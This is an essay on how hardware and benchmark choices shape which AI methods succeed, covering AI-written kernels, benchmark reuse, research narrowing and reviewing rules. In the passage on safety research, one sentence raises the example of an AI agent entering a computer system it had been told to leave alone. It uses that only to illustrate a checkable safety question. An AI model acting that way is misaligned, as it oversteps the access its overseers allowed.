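AI agents can now write much of the missing software. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes agents that wrote correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip the company tried, including chips of its own design that were absent from the models' training data. Development time fell from weeks to hours. The kernels that Huawei's *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) wrote for GPUs and another type of AI chip ran 1.46 times as fast, on average, as PyTorch's standard ones.

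Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports an even larger saving. Anthropic says its model cut the software work of moving to a new AMD GPU from as much as 12 months to about three days, and wrote almost all of the kernels by itself. The three days covered one model's prompt processing, the stage in which it reads its input. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had also used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal model-serving software working on AMD hardware. The firm thinks AMD is well placed for this kind of work because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. AMD now has a multiyear agreement with Anthropic to use Claude to speed up AMD's software development.

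*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on 110 PyTorch operations and six makes of chip. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, wrote correct kernels for 83% to 96% of the operations on every make. It needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on the other chips as on those from NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. But even the slowest case took only 18 hours for all 110 operations, compared with nine on NVIDIA.

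Other agents did much worse on chips not made by NVIDIA. AutoKernel's share of correct kernels fell from 87% on NVIDIA chips to 25% on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Correct kernels can also be slow. On one chip from an unnamed maker, Claude Code's kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of existing ones.

These results mostly concern standard operations, but a new type of method needs unusual ones. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 specialised operations from vLLM, a program for running language models, only on NVIDIA chips. Claude Code got 68% of them right, compared with 92% of the standard PyTorch operations. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but someone inventing an unusual design should expect less help from them than a company that wants to change chip suppliers.

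Agents also improve software for the dominant chips. *CUDA Agent* (2026), for example, trains a model to write faster kernels for NVIDIA's own platform. A new method may therefore become much easier to try and still lag as far behind the established one as before. AMD's GPUs, like NVIDIA's, work best when multiplying large matrices. AI-written code has clearly reduced the work of moving between such chips, but there is much less evidence that it does the same for methods that need a different kind of chip.

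### The two lotteries side by side

| | Hardware lottery | Benchmark lottery |
|---|---|---|
| What a method needs | Speed on common machines and good software | High scores on the standard tasks |
| Who has control | Chip companies and their largest customers | Benchmark makers, reviewers, contest organisers and AI companies |
| How fast it can change | Years for chips, now days or weeks for some software | Months to a few years |
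| Cost of leaving the usual path | Slow experiments, new kernels, perhaps a new chip | Little money, but a risk of rejection |
| How a loser could be vindicated | Someone builds the right software or machine | Someone tests it on other tasks |

Benchmarks cost far less to create than chips. Maintainers spent over 6,000 hours on the tasks in FrontierCode, an unusually expensive benchmark. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time cost about $1.2 million. Developing the cheapest chip in Hooker's range costs 25 times as much, and its buyers would still need software. Few of the university groups that can create a benchmark by themselves could also create a chip.

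Control over hardware is also more concentrated than control over benchmarks, which is spread among many reviewers. A chip maker needs customers who will use the product for more than three years, so it designs for methods that already make money. Reviewers can change their minds without spending anything. But in practice, a field can stick to its benchmarks out of habit for years, while AI companies have a strong financial reason to get their software running on a cheaper chip.

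It is usually easier to retest a method that lost the benchmark lottery than one that lost the hardware lottery. Tay and colleagues did so in one paper by running convolutional networks and a Transformer on tasks outside GLUE. A method that needs a machine nobody has built may have to wait much longer. Hooker's example is Charles Babbage's programmable computer, designed in 1837. He never finished it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts, and engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later. Most cases are less extreme. Capsule networks run on CPUs, so researchers can measure how accurate a small one is, but they can't easily find out whether it would keep any advantage at the size where ordinary networks do best.

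### A method that passes one test and fails the other

Convolutional networks for text ran well on the available hardware, but the benchmark tasks suited them poorly. Convolution is one of the operations that engineers have optimized most. In tests by Mince and colleagues, PyTorch's standard convolution function took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, the smallest relative slowdown of any PyTorch function they tested. Convolutional networks therefore run well on GPUs, the usual chips, and lose relatively little speed on TPUs, the main alternative.

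Convolutional networks had trouble on GLUE, where most tasks ask a model to compare two texts. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, they did well on single texts but needed an added layer of cross-attention to come close to a Transformer on pairs. A benchmark with more single-text tasks would have made the gap on pairs matter less, but a faster chip would not have closed it.

Capsule networks, by contrast, are meant for recognising objects in photographs, so a set of good kernels might solve their main problem, but a new benchmark would not. Anyone who wants to revive a neglected method should therefore first find out which kind of obstacle it faced.

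### How the two lotteries combine

Hardware also affects benchmark scores directly. Suppose method N is 2 points better than method M when both get the same amount of training, and that each doubling of training adds 1 point to either. Researchers usually have a fixed number of hours on a chip. If M runs *r* times as fast as N, it gets *r* times as much training in those hours, and its lead on the benchmark is

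log₂(*r*) − 2 points.

Now suppose that M starts out eight times as fast, and that each new chip doubles the speed of M's operations but not N's:

| Chip | M's speed compared with N's | M's lead |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 times | 1 point |
| Second | 16 times | 2 points |
| Third | 32 times | 3 points |

M's lead grows although neither design has changed. N would be 2 points ahead if the methods were compared after equal amounts of calculation, but someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that N was not worth pursuing. A company that pays for chips by the hour would still be right to choose M today.

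M's success then gives companies a reason to build more chips for M. Computer Architecture Today, a blog of ACM's computer architecture group, describes this as a loop in which hardware favours certain methods, those methods dominate, and companies build even more specialised chips for them. Benchmarks help sustain this loop. In 2019 Barham and Isard complained that engineers were doing an excellent job of speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Established methods therefore benefit both from hardware that suits them and from the tuning and attention that winning methods attract.

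Hardware also affects which tasks are chosen, because someone who wants many groups to use a benchmark has to choose tasks those groups can run. In the Long Range Arena, the longest task was too demanding for an ordinary Transformer to run. A comparison that includes the Transformer has to leave that task out or count it as a failure, and leaving it out hides a weakness of the most popular design. How often benchmark makers reject tasks for this reason is unknown, since they rarely record the tasks they reject.

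Methods that need a lot of computing power benefit from both lotteries. Large benchmarks with plentiful data give them room to improve, and their results persuade companies to buy more of the chips they run on. A method that does well with 500 examples on a laptop gets neither advantage.

### How much of this is luck?

In a real lottery, the winners are random. The GPU story comes closest to this, because neural network researchers had no part in the games market that paid for the chips they needed. Hooker calls it a "hardware fluke". But some of the luck came from a deliberate decision. According to Computer Architecture Today, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had bet on making graphics chips programmable, and the bet succeeded when AlexNet appeared.

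The capsule network problems and the failures that Mince and colleagues measured are not random. Anyone who repeated the experiments with the same software would get much the same results, because the system consistently favours some operations. Companies also deliberately design today's AI chips for neural networks. Computer Architecture Today suggests that "planned economy" may now be a better description than "lottery".

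*The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranks models on different tasks and shows that the choice of tasks affects the ranking, but not that anyone chose the tasks by chance. GLUE gave a systematic advantage to models that compare two texts, and its designers had deliberately allowed for cross-attention. The role of luck is clearest in near-ties, where a different random selection of questions can change the winner.

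Bad luck and systematic advantage need different remedies. More tasks or repeated runs will average out bad luck, but they will not remove a systematic advantage if every run uses the same kind of chip. The word "lottery" may still feel right to an inventor, since nobody could have known in 1989 that chips developed for video games would make neural networks practical.

### Are methods that use computers well simply better?

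Many researchers would say that nothing unfair happened. Rich Sutton made a well-known version of this case in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Computer Architecture Today summarises as the claim that the methods that make the best use of more computing power will inevitably win. People who use AI want good results at a low price, and a design that needs a chip that doesn't exist gives them neither. Everyone also benefits from improvements to a shared type of hardware.

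Hooker could reply that computing power is not a single quantity. The same cat-recognition task took either 16,000 CPU cores or a handful of GPUs. In 1990 neural networks made poor use of the available computers, so anyone who judged methods by how well they used those computers would have rejected them. Sutton could answer that neural networks eventually succeeded, as the lesson predicts. But they succeeded only after another industry had paid for the right chips, and Hooker objects to the decades of delay.

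Hooker also suggested in 2020 that bigger networks were bringing smaller and smaller gains, citing two image networks, one with almost twice as many parameters as the other but only about one point more accurate. That argument has held up poorly, because developers have since trained much larger networks that are far more capable. Hooker adds that the human brain learns from far fewer examples and uses about as much power as an electric shaver. This proves that a very different kind of intelligence is possible, but not that anyone could build one soon.

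The main disagreement is about how likely it is that a much better method exists but runs badly on today's chips. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote the Computer Architecture Today post, think the possibility justifies making specialised chips more flexible, so that new methods could run on them, though they admit this is the hardest option. They note that one algorithm for finding similar items in a large collection brought a speed-up comparable to that from four decades of better chips, about 30,000 times.

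AI-written kernels now make it easier to look for such methods. Researchers could take designs that people abandoned because they ran slowly, have agents write good kernels for them, and compare them with standard networks after equal training. If several of the abandoned designs did better, Hooker's worry would look well founded. If they still did worse, the chips had probably not caused researchers to overlook many good methods.

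## Does agreement on common tasks help or harm research?

Researchers who want to revive an abandoned design have to show that it outperforms its rivals on a test that the rivals' supporters also accept, so even critics of standard benchmarks need some agreement on tasks. Critics and defenders disagree about what a field gives up when everyone works on the same few tasks.

### Fields that never settled on a test

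When researchers don't agree on a common test, the order in which methods rank can depend on how each researcher runs the comparison. This can happen in research on recommender systems, where researchers choose their own data, training and test splits, and metrics. A widely used test hides a film that each user liked and checks whether the program ranks it near the top. Some researchers rank the hidden film against the whole catalogue, while others save time by ranking it against about 100 random films. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle showed in 2020 that this shortcut can reverse the order of the methods.

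In an invented example, two programs rank a catalogue of 10,000 films. Program A ranks the hidden film 100th for every user, while program B ranks it fifth for one user in five and 3,000th for everyone else.

| How often the hidden film makes the top ten | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the whole catalogue | 0% | 20% |
| Against 100 random films | almost 100% | 20% |

A ranks only about one film in a hundred above the hidden film, so a random sample of 100 rarely contains ten that rank higher. A's inventor could therefore truthfully report an overwhelming win on such samples, even though a website that shows ten suggestions should choose B.

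In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. Weak baselines were part of the problem. A common dataset alone would not have fixed that, but a shared leaderboard would at least have made the simple methods' best scores hard to overlook.

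Atari researchers share the same games but have often run them differently. Marlos Machado and colleagues listed the differences in 2018. Some researchers ended a round when the player lost a life, others when the game was over. Some trained for longer, and some reported the best score during training instead of the final one. Suppose program M scores 400, 900, 300, 800 and 350 at five points in its training, and program N scores 500, 550, 600, 600 and 620. M leads by 900 to 620 on best scores, but N leads by 620 to 350 on final scores, so each program's author can claim the record by choosing the measure that favors it.

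Koch and Peterson describe how, before the speech contests of the late 1980s, rival schools of AI could not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for, and grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers looked for clues in the speakers' body language, perspiration and nervousness. The contests' count of correctly transcribed words was a big improvement.

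### What shared tasks make possible

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes a much larger claim for common tasks. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which means that a researcher can repeat someone else's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes. This requires shared data, shared code and a challenge with a defined task, a metric and a public leaderboard. Donoho explains what goes wrong if one of them is missing:

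| Missing part | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Nobody has defined the task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | Competitors can't build on each other's work | The Netflix competition |
| Shared data | There is no common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

With all three, a newcomer can start from the best published method, change one part and find out the same day whether the score improved. Others can copy the change and add their own. Researchers can also use the score to decide which of many new papers are worth reproducing.

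Quick feedback can also change researchers' attitudes. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) retells Mark Liberman's observation that researchers who resented being scored by their funders were soon scoring themselves as often as they could. Liberman compared the habit to gambling and called it addictive. Campolo argues that benchmarks also calmed disputes in the field, because people with incompatible theories could accept the same ranking. But he adds that benchmark results can't explain why a field chose those benchmarks.

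A common task can reward more than accuracy. Donoho's examples include Benchopt, a French-funded project that compares optimisation algorithms on both speed and accuracy.

Donoho's evidence that sharing caused the progress is weaker. He points out that fields with all three parts have moved faster than others, but it may be easier both to hold challenges and to make progress when problems are easy to score. He also estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as when the smartphone era began, which alone could explain much of the progress in AI. Challenges do not guarantee success either. Koch and Peterson mention a 2017 competition that used data from a study of American families to test whether machine learning could help social science. The models of the time failed because the data were too sparse.

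Competing on benchmarks has also become more expensive. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024, *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*) counted the experimental results in the tables of each year's 50 most-cited computational linguistics papers from 2014 to 2023. By 2023, most of these papers reported between 100 and 300 results, and some reported up to 1,000. They also estimate that training a large model costs about as much as the annual research budget of an American university in the top 15%, or roughly a hundred times the median university's research budget. A student can still download the data and the scoring code, but may not be able to afford a competitive entry.

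They conclude that the field should give up its attachment to these tables. The tables seem the wrong target, at least for the cost, since companies would train large models to sell them even if no journal printed a table. Their argument about publication is better. If reviewers accept only papers that beat earlier results, every published paper will report a win, so readers learn very little from one.

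### Why reusing the test did not ruin it

Statisticians also had reason to expect trouble, because researchers kept using the same test data. The website Papers With Code counted more than 15,000 papers that reported results on CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test images.

Reuse is harmless if nobody looks at the results before building a model. Suppose 15,000 people each build one model without seeing any test scores. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the models at once) says that with *N* questions and *k* models, the chance that any score is off by more than *t* is at most

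2*k* exp(−2*Nt*²).

With 10,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that all 15,000 scores are within 2.6 percentage points of the models' true accuracy.

In practice, researchers do look at test results, so this guarantee no longer holds. The majority vote of random guesses that scored about 53% after 100 submissions would score about 84% after 15,000. Textbooks therefore told researchers to lock the test set away, but benchmark makers published it online.

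Hardt concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". As in the ImageNet retests, models' rankings carry over to new data even though their scores do not, and even CIFAR-10 ranks popular models in much the same order as ImageNet. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. He thinks the field got away with its methods "mostly by sheer luck", but a ranking that holds on new data is useful even if luck explains it.

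Hardt's argument is a strong defence of a benchmark like ImageNet, but he limits how far it extends. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, so a worse model may have seen more material like the test and score higher for that reason. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Suites that combine many tasks also lack ImageNet's stability, so his argument does little to defend GLUE, the main target of Dehghani and colleagues' criticism. A stable ranking of existing methods also doesn't show whether the benchmark discouraged people from developing others.

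### From shared tests to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson accept much of the case for benchmarks but think relying on them also did the field some harm. They contrast two ways of judging research. In "organic" evaluation, reviewers and later readers weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory power, over several years. "Formal" evaluation applies one or a few measures fixed in advance and gives a quick answer. Most sciences use both, but AI research came to rely mainly on formal evaluation, with accuracy as the measure.

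They call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single productive crop. They support this with interviews and with 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords related to five approaches to AI and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while research on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

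Because the number of papers on other approaches stayed level, their share could fall without any drop in output. Suppose the other approaches produce 1,000 papers a year throughout, while neural networks grow from 100 papers to 9,000. Their share falls from 91% to 10%. Koch and Peterson reasonably reply that an approach that stands still in a rapidly growing field loses relevance. But their figures show that newcomers and new money went to neural networks, a milder change than the image of one crop replacing the rest suggests.

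The timing also complicates their account. Benchmarks had been spreading through the field for 25 years before 2012, and in that time several families of methods were popular in turn. Koch and Peterson explain that researchers did not yet judge methods by accuracy alone. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves.

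Scarce computing and data also kept the different approaches competitive until graphics processors and large datasets gave neural networks the advantage. From then on, the safest way to get a paper accepted was to start with the best neural network and improve it slightly. Companies were cautious for similar reasons. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, while a conceptual breakthrough is unpredictable.

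Money also gave large companies more influence over the field. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Benchmarks help explain why everyone else took the same approach so quickly, but not why those companies had so much data and money.

The University of Chicago's page *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning* summarises Koch's view more strongly, calling the move from peer review to benchmarking pivotal in the field's "collapse on deep learning". The revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, instead describes a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. These networks were also hard to interpret, which made them harder to judge in other ways, so researchers relied more on benchmarks. This account fits the timing better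 because it doesn't require benchmarks to have caused the change alone.

### Ideas that wait for a use

Lotfi and colleagues base their position paper on the point that some methods become valuable only after looking useless for a long time. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later took on another. Some of the small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw.

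Their examples from science follow the same pattern. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and it became essential to general relativity about sixty years later. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Researchers could not have set a benchmark for these later uses, because nobody knew about them.

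Lotfi and colleagues argue that an idea must survive its unfashionable period to be reused later, and that benchmarks make survival less likely. They call this effect an "exaptation tax". Even a small annual effect could add up. For example, an unfashionable line of work with a 5% chance of dying out each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If the pressure to compete on benchmarks doubles the annual risk to 10%, the chance of lasting that long falls to 12%.

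Published ideas can outlive the people who work on them. Anyone could have picked up Linnainmaa's thesis later, though few people were likely to find it. When a group breaks up, the field also loses the group's unpublished knowledge of how to make a method work. This matters more for a method that is hard to get working, like a neural network, than for a theorem.

The paper's examples unevenly support its claim that benchmarks endanger new ideas. U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images, later became the core of many image generators. But it had won a contest in its original field in 2015, so a benchmark helped establish it. Attention came out of research on machine translation, where teams had competed on BLEU scores for years. These cases suggest a weaker conclusion, that a field benefits from having several communities with different tests.

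LSTM, a type of network that can hold on to information over long sequences, is a better example. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. It attracted citations slowly for about a decade while support vector machines were in favour, and later powered voice assistants. But it shows only that an idea can survive an unfavourable period, not how many ideas failed to.

### Has research narrowed?

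Answering this question requires measuring the variety of research across a whole field. For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified the AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a public archive where researchers share papers, often before formal review. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and had 557 topics after removing those that were too general or too hard to interpret.

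They measured diversity in several ways because "variety" can mean different things. One measure looks at how evenly papers are spread across topics. Another considers only how different the topics are from one another. A third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two. If *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, the index is

sum of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics.

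Suppose one field divides its papers equally among three similar topics, each 0.2 from the others, and a second field divides them equally between two very different topics, 0.9 apart. The first field covers more topics, but its index is 0.13 and the second field's is 0.45, counting each pair in both directions.

Klinger and colleagues conclude that the diversity of AI research has stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing so fast that 60% of its papers appeared after 2018. Lotfi and colleagues overstate this finding when they say that AI research has come to focus on narrower themes, which would mean that diversity had fallen. They use "stagnated" later in the same paper. A count of topics could also miss a lack of variety in methods, since researchers who used neural networks for medicine, robotics and law would cover more topics with the same tool.

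Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse but more influential than academic research. Companies specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, ethics and uses in health. Companies and universities publish at many of the same conferences and use many of the same benchmarks, so benchmarks alone can't explain this difference. Money, access to data and the need to develop products are more likely causes.

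The study did not measure the influence of benchmarks, and its explanations for narrowing come mainly from economics. When more people use a technology, others build tools and train workers for it, which attracts still more users. A single researcher has little reason to keep working on an alternative, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Klinger and colleagues give two examples from industries that had no leaderboards: the combustion engine displaced steam and electric cars, and early military demand locked nuclear power into a reactor design less suited to civilian use.

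Lotfi and colleagues cite a newer and much larger study as confirmation. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41 million research papers and found that AI tools increase individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics that scientists collectively study. But that study is about how using AI affects science, whereas the dispute over benchmarks is about how AI researchers judge their own methods. Scientists might crowd into subjects with plenty of data because AI works best there, whether or not those subjects have a benchmark. The study adds to the concern about narrowing but is hardly evidence that benchmarks caused it.

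There is good evidence that neural networks came to dominate and fairly good evidence that the range of topics stopped growing, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks are to blame. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that benchmarks plausibly amplify a narrowing that computing costs, industrial organisation and effective methods also produce. That seems about right, but nobody has measured how much benchmarks contribute. Even with perfectly fair tests, a field would narrow if one method were better at most things.

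### Does success settle the question?

Lotfi and colleagues agree that benchmark-driven research produced AlphaFold, diffusion models and today's language models. But they argue that benchmarks could only select from methods that already existed, and that neural networks existed because a few researchers had kept working on them when they were out of favour. In their view, the field has used existing ideas more than it has developed new ones.

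The success of neural networks refutes the claim that common tasks stop progress, but it can't show whether a more varied field would have moved faster or slower. The history can support either side. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through decades of benchmarks, and a benchmark result then persuaded the rest of the field within months. If exploration survived that period, the pressure to work on favored methods can't have been overwhelming, but nobody knows whether the next unfashionable method will have equally persistent supporters.

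Success on a task can also leave a scientific question open. Structural biologists had held a contest every two years to predict protein shapes, with clear goals and metrics, long before Google DeepMind entered. DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the task, but Koch and Peterson point out that biologists still do not understand how a protein folds into its shape. The prediction may be enough for someone designing a drug, but a field that rewarded only the score would have little reason to keep studying the question.

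Lotfi and colleagues add that past success with common tasks is a poor guide for safety research. People agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they disagree about what it means for a system to be interpretable or aligned with human values. A field that adopted an early measure of alignment might therefore get very good at something other than alignment.

This argument is strongest where values conflict, as in deciding how to balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. It is weaker for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether an AI agent entered a computer system it had been told to leave alone. Safety research includes both kinds of question, so it is too broad to exempt from common tasks.

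### Losses that nobody can see

Critics can also call the exaptation tax unfalsifiable, because every neglected idea that Lotfi and colleagues mention eventually succeeded, and nobody can list the ones that were lost for good. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, but they argue that when nobody knows which directions will matter, less variety means an expected loss even if no particular loss is visible. They compare the situation to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, but many people still accept that preserving biodiversity is wise.

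The comparison between neglect and extinction is only partly convincing, because neglect can be reversed. The expected-cost argument shows only that variety has some value. Money spent on unfashionable methods can't be spent on improving the ones that work, and the argument gives no way to compare the benefits of these two uses.

But some lost ideas can be seen in hindsight. Donoho, who is no critic of common tasks, writes in a footnote that other designs could have matched AlexNet's 2012 improvement on ImageNet, and that some were easier to explain and needed far less computation. He thinks that if someone had entered one of them, it might have attracted the same investment and led to its own improved successors. He bases this partly on earlier decades, when challenges repeatedly brought other kinds of methods up to human performance on tasks such as recognising faces and voices.

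Donoho thus defends the contest while treating the winner as partly accidental, which is close to the idea of the benchmark lottery. Researchers can check the comparison with AlexNet, but the wave of successors is a guess, because a design that matched AlexNet in 2012 might not have kept improving with more data and computing power as neural networks did. The objection therefore undermines any estimate of how much benchmarks have held back the field, but not the claim that they can make it overlook good methods.

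### Fast agreement and reliable agreement

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 model of scientific communities, which Lotfi and colleagues cite, makes the trade-off more precise. Scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one, whose rate they don't. Each uses whichever seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their opinion. If everyone thinks the new method is worse, nobody tests it, so no new evidence can correct a mistake. Zollman found that well-connected communities agreed faster, but less connected ones were more likely to agree on the better method.

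A simplified version shows why. Suppose a new method is really better, and each test favours it 60% of the time. Researchers drop it for good if the unfavourable tests ever outnumber the favourable ones by two, and adopt it if the favourable ones lead by four. Five groups each run one test a year. They can either pool every result and decide together or work separately:

| | Pooled results | Separate groups |
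|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone drops a better method | 39% | 0.9% |
| Average time to decide about a better method | under 2 years | about 8 years for each group |
| Chance that somebody adopts a worse method | 12% | 47% |

(In the last row, each test favours the new method only 40% of the time.) If the groups pool their results, an unlucky start can end the research everywhere, whereas all five groups would have to be unlucky for that to happen if they worked separately. But working separately takes much longer and is much more likely to leave at least one group attached to a bad method.

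Separation helps more when the methods are harder to tell apart. If each test favoured the better method 90% of the time, the pooled community would drop it only about 1.2% of the time. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect likewise occurs only when learning is difficult. A method that wins by a large margin, as AlexNet did, needs little protection from fast agreement. The risk is greater for a method whose advantage is small or slow to emerge, because early tests may easily miss it.

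The model also assumes that every test supplies new evidence about the right question, but papers that share a benchmark can all repeat its bias. Groups that each use their own task can't compare scores, so they would eventually need a common test to find out which of them was right. If one group chose that test alone, it might well choose one that suited its own method.

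## Ways to make the choice of tasks less arbitrary

Someone has to choose the tasks in any common test. Some proposed remedies involve publishing that choice and the reasons for it, so that other people can dispute it. Others are meant to make the choice neutral by using a formula or an outside source of data, though these also contain choices, which are harder to see.

### Rules for reviewers

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers not to reject a paper because its scores are not the best. The organisers of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, did this in *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020). They suggested asking "state of which art?", since a method can also improve efficiency or interpretability. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* (2021) repeated the rule for the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

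ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for these conferences, now has stricter rules for reviewers. They can count a result below the state of the art against a paper only if its authors claimed a state-of-the-art result. They should list requests for extra experiments as suggestions unless the paper's argument depends on them. They must also justify insisting on an extra comparison, including one on a familiar dataset that the paper left out.

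It is hard to tell how well the rules work. In its report on reviewing for the 2023 conference, ACL found that authors complained most often about "lazy thinking", which includes dismissing a paper for being "not SOTA". But authors mainly complain about reviews with low scores, so their complaints are a poor guide to how often reviewers break the rules. Authors may also have complained more because they could cite the rules.

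*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied reviews from 2022, after the rules against lazy thinking were introduced. GPT-4 picked out suspicious passages, and experts labelled 500 of them. The most common problem was unjustified requests for extra experiments. The study shows that the habit survived but not whether it became rarer, because GPT-4 chose the passages and the study included no reviews from before the rules.

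Part of the problem was how the rules were worded. When two experts used the original guidelines to label the same 50 passages, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed on which passages were harmless, but not on which rule the others broke. Their agreement rose to 0.52 on a new set of passages, using guidelines with fuller descriptions and an example of each problem. In a separate experiment, people preferred reviews whose writers had revised them using these labels, and found them more thorough and more useful to authors.

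Enforcement is recent. Authors have been able to report bad reviews since October 2024, and since May 2025 a "highly irresponsible" reviewer may lose the right to submit papers to the next round. The examples given are extremely short, rude or machine-written reviews, so a reviewer who politely demands one more benchmark runs little risk. Reviewers are also overloaded, and people short of time are more likely to rely on a familiar score. According to ACL Rolling Review (2026), the May 2026 round drew about 17,000 submissions, and the number of submissions is growing much faster than the number of reviewers.

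Even if everyone followed the rules, they would do little to change which benchmarks count as standard. Researchers would no longer have to get the best score on GLUE, but they might still feel they had to report a score. To address this, Dehghani and colleagues propose a checklist for the people overseeing reviews, who would check whether a demand for a certain dataset has any reason behind it beyond the dataset's "must-have" status, and whether the authors could afford the experiment. Dehghani and colleagues would keep standard benchmarks as a basic check on new methods. This seems a sensible compromise, because if reviewers could never ask for a missing result, authors could more easily hide bad ones.

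### Credit for new datasets

Reviewers can accept an alternative benchmark only if somebody has built it, and researchers have long treated building benchmarks as a chore that earns little credit. To change this, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS created a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and a journal for research on data followed. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues argue in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) that more recognition would also encourage people to build and document datasets more carefully.

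Thousands of benchmarks already exist and most get little use, so a shortage is not the main problem. Longjohn and colleagues note that people usually test on the datasets that earlier papers used, while good alternatives go undiscovered. Publishing a new benchmark would change little by itself. In the urn model, if a new benchmark starts with one paper and a competing one starts with 99, the new benchmark's expected share stays at 1%.

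Longjohn and colleagues want the websites that store datasets to make them easier to find, for example by letting people search by type of data and task. But knowing about a better dataset may not be enough to make researchers switch. The documentation for a widely used set of German bank records mixed up the codes for eight variables, so that it described renters as home owners. Groemping traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the 1994 version has remained popular. Researchers who switched would have been unable to compare their results with earlier papers.

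Publication tracks probably work best with reviewer rules. Authors who use an unfamiliar benchmark can cite a peer-reviewed paper that explains its purpose, which gives reviewers less reason to demand the usual benchmark. Longjohn and colleagues accept that their proposals depend on wider changes in the field's norms.

### Open calls and difficulty filters

An open call lets people outside the organising team propose tasks. SuperGLUE's designers issued one, and BIG-bench, a 2022 suite of tasks for language models, did the same on a much larger scale. Anyone could submit a task through the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 450 people at 132 institutions produced more than 200 tasks.

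An open call makes a suite less likely to reflect one laboratory's habits, but most contributors belong to the same field, and the organisers still decide what to accept. A very large suite also creates a new selection problem, because few people want to run all of it. Many researchers instead use BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater.

SuperGLUE's designers filtered by difficulty too, dropping tasks that BERT already did too well. They had a good reason, since a replacement for GLUE needed room for improvement. But choosing tasks that one model does badly can tilt a comparison between that model and others. Take two invented models that are equally good over six tasks:

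| Task | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 65 |
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 | 65 | 80 |
| 6 | 60 | 85 |
| Mean of all six | 75 | 75 |

If the organisers test only X and drop every task on which it scores 80 or more, tasks 4 to 6 remain and Y leads by 85 to 65. If they apply the same rule to Y, tasks 1 to 3 remain and X leads by 85 to 65.

The size of the tilt depends on how alike the models are. Suppose two models are equally good on average, their scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between their scores is *r*. If organisers keep the half of the tasks on which one model does worst, and the scores follow a bell curve, the other model's expected lead is about

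0.8 × *s* × (1 − *r*).

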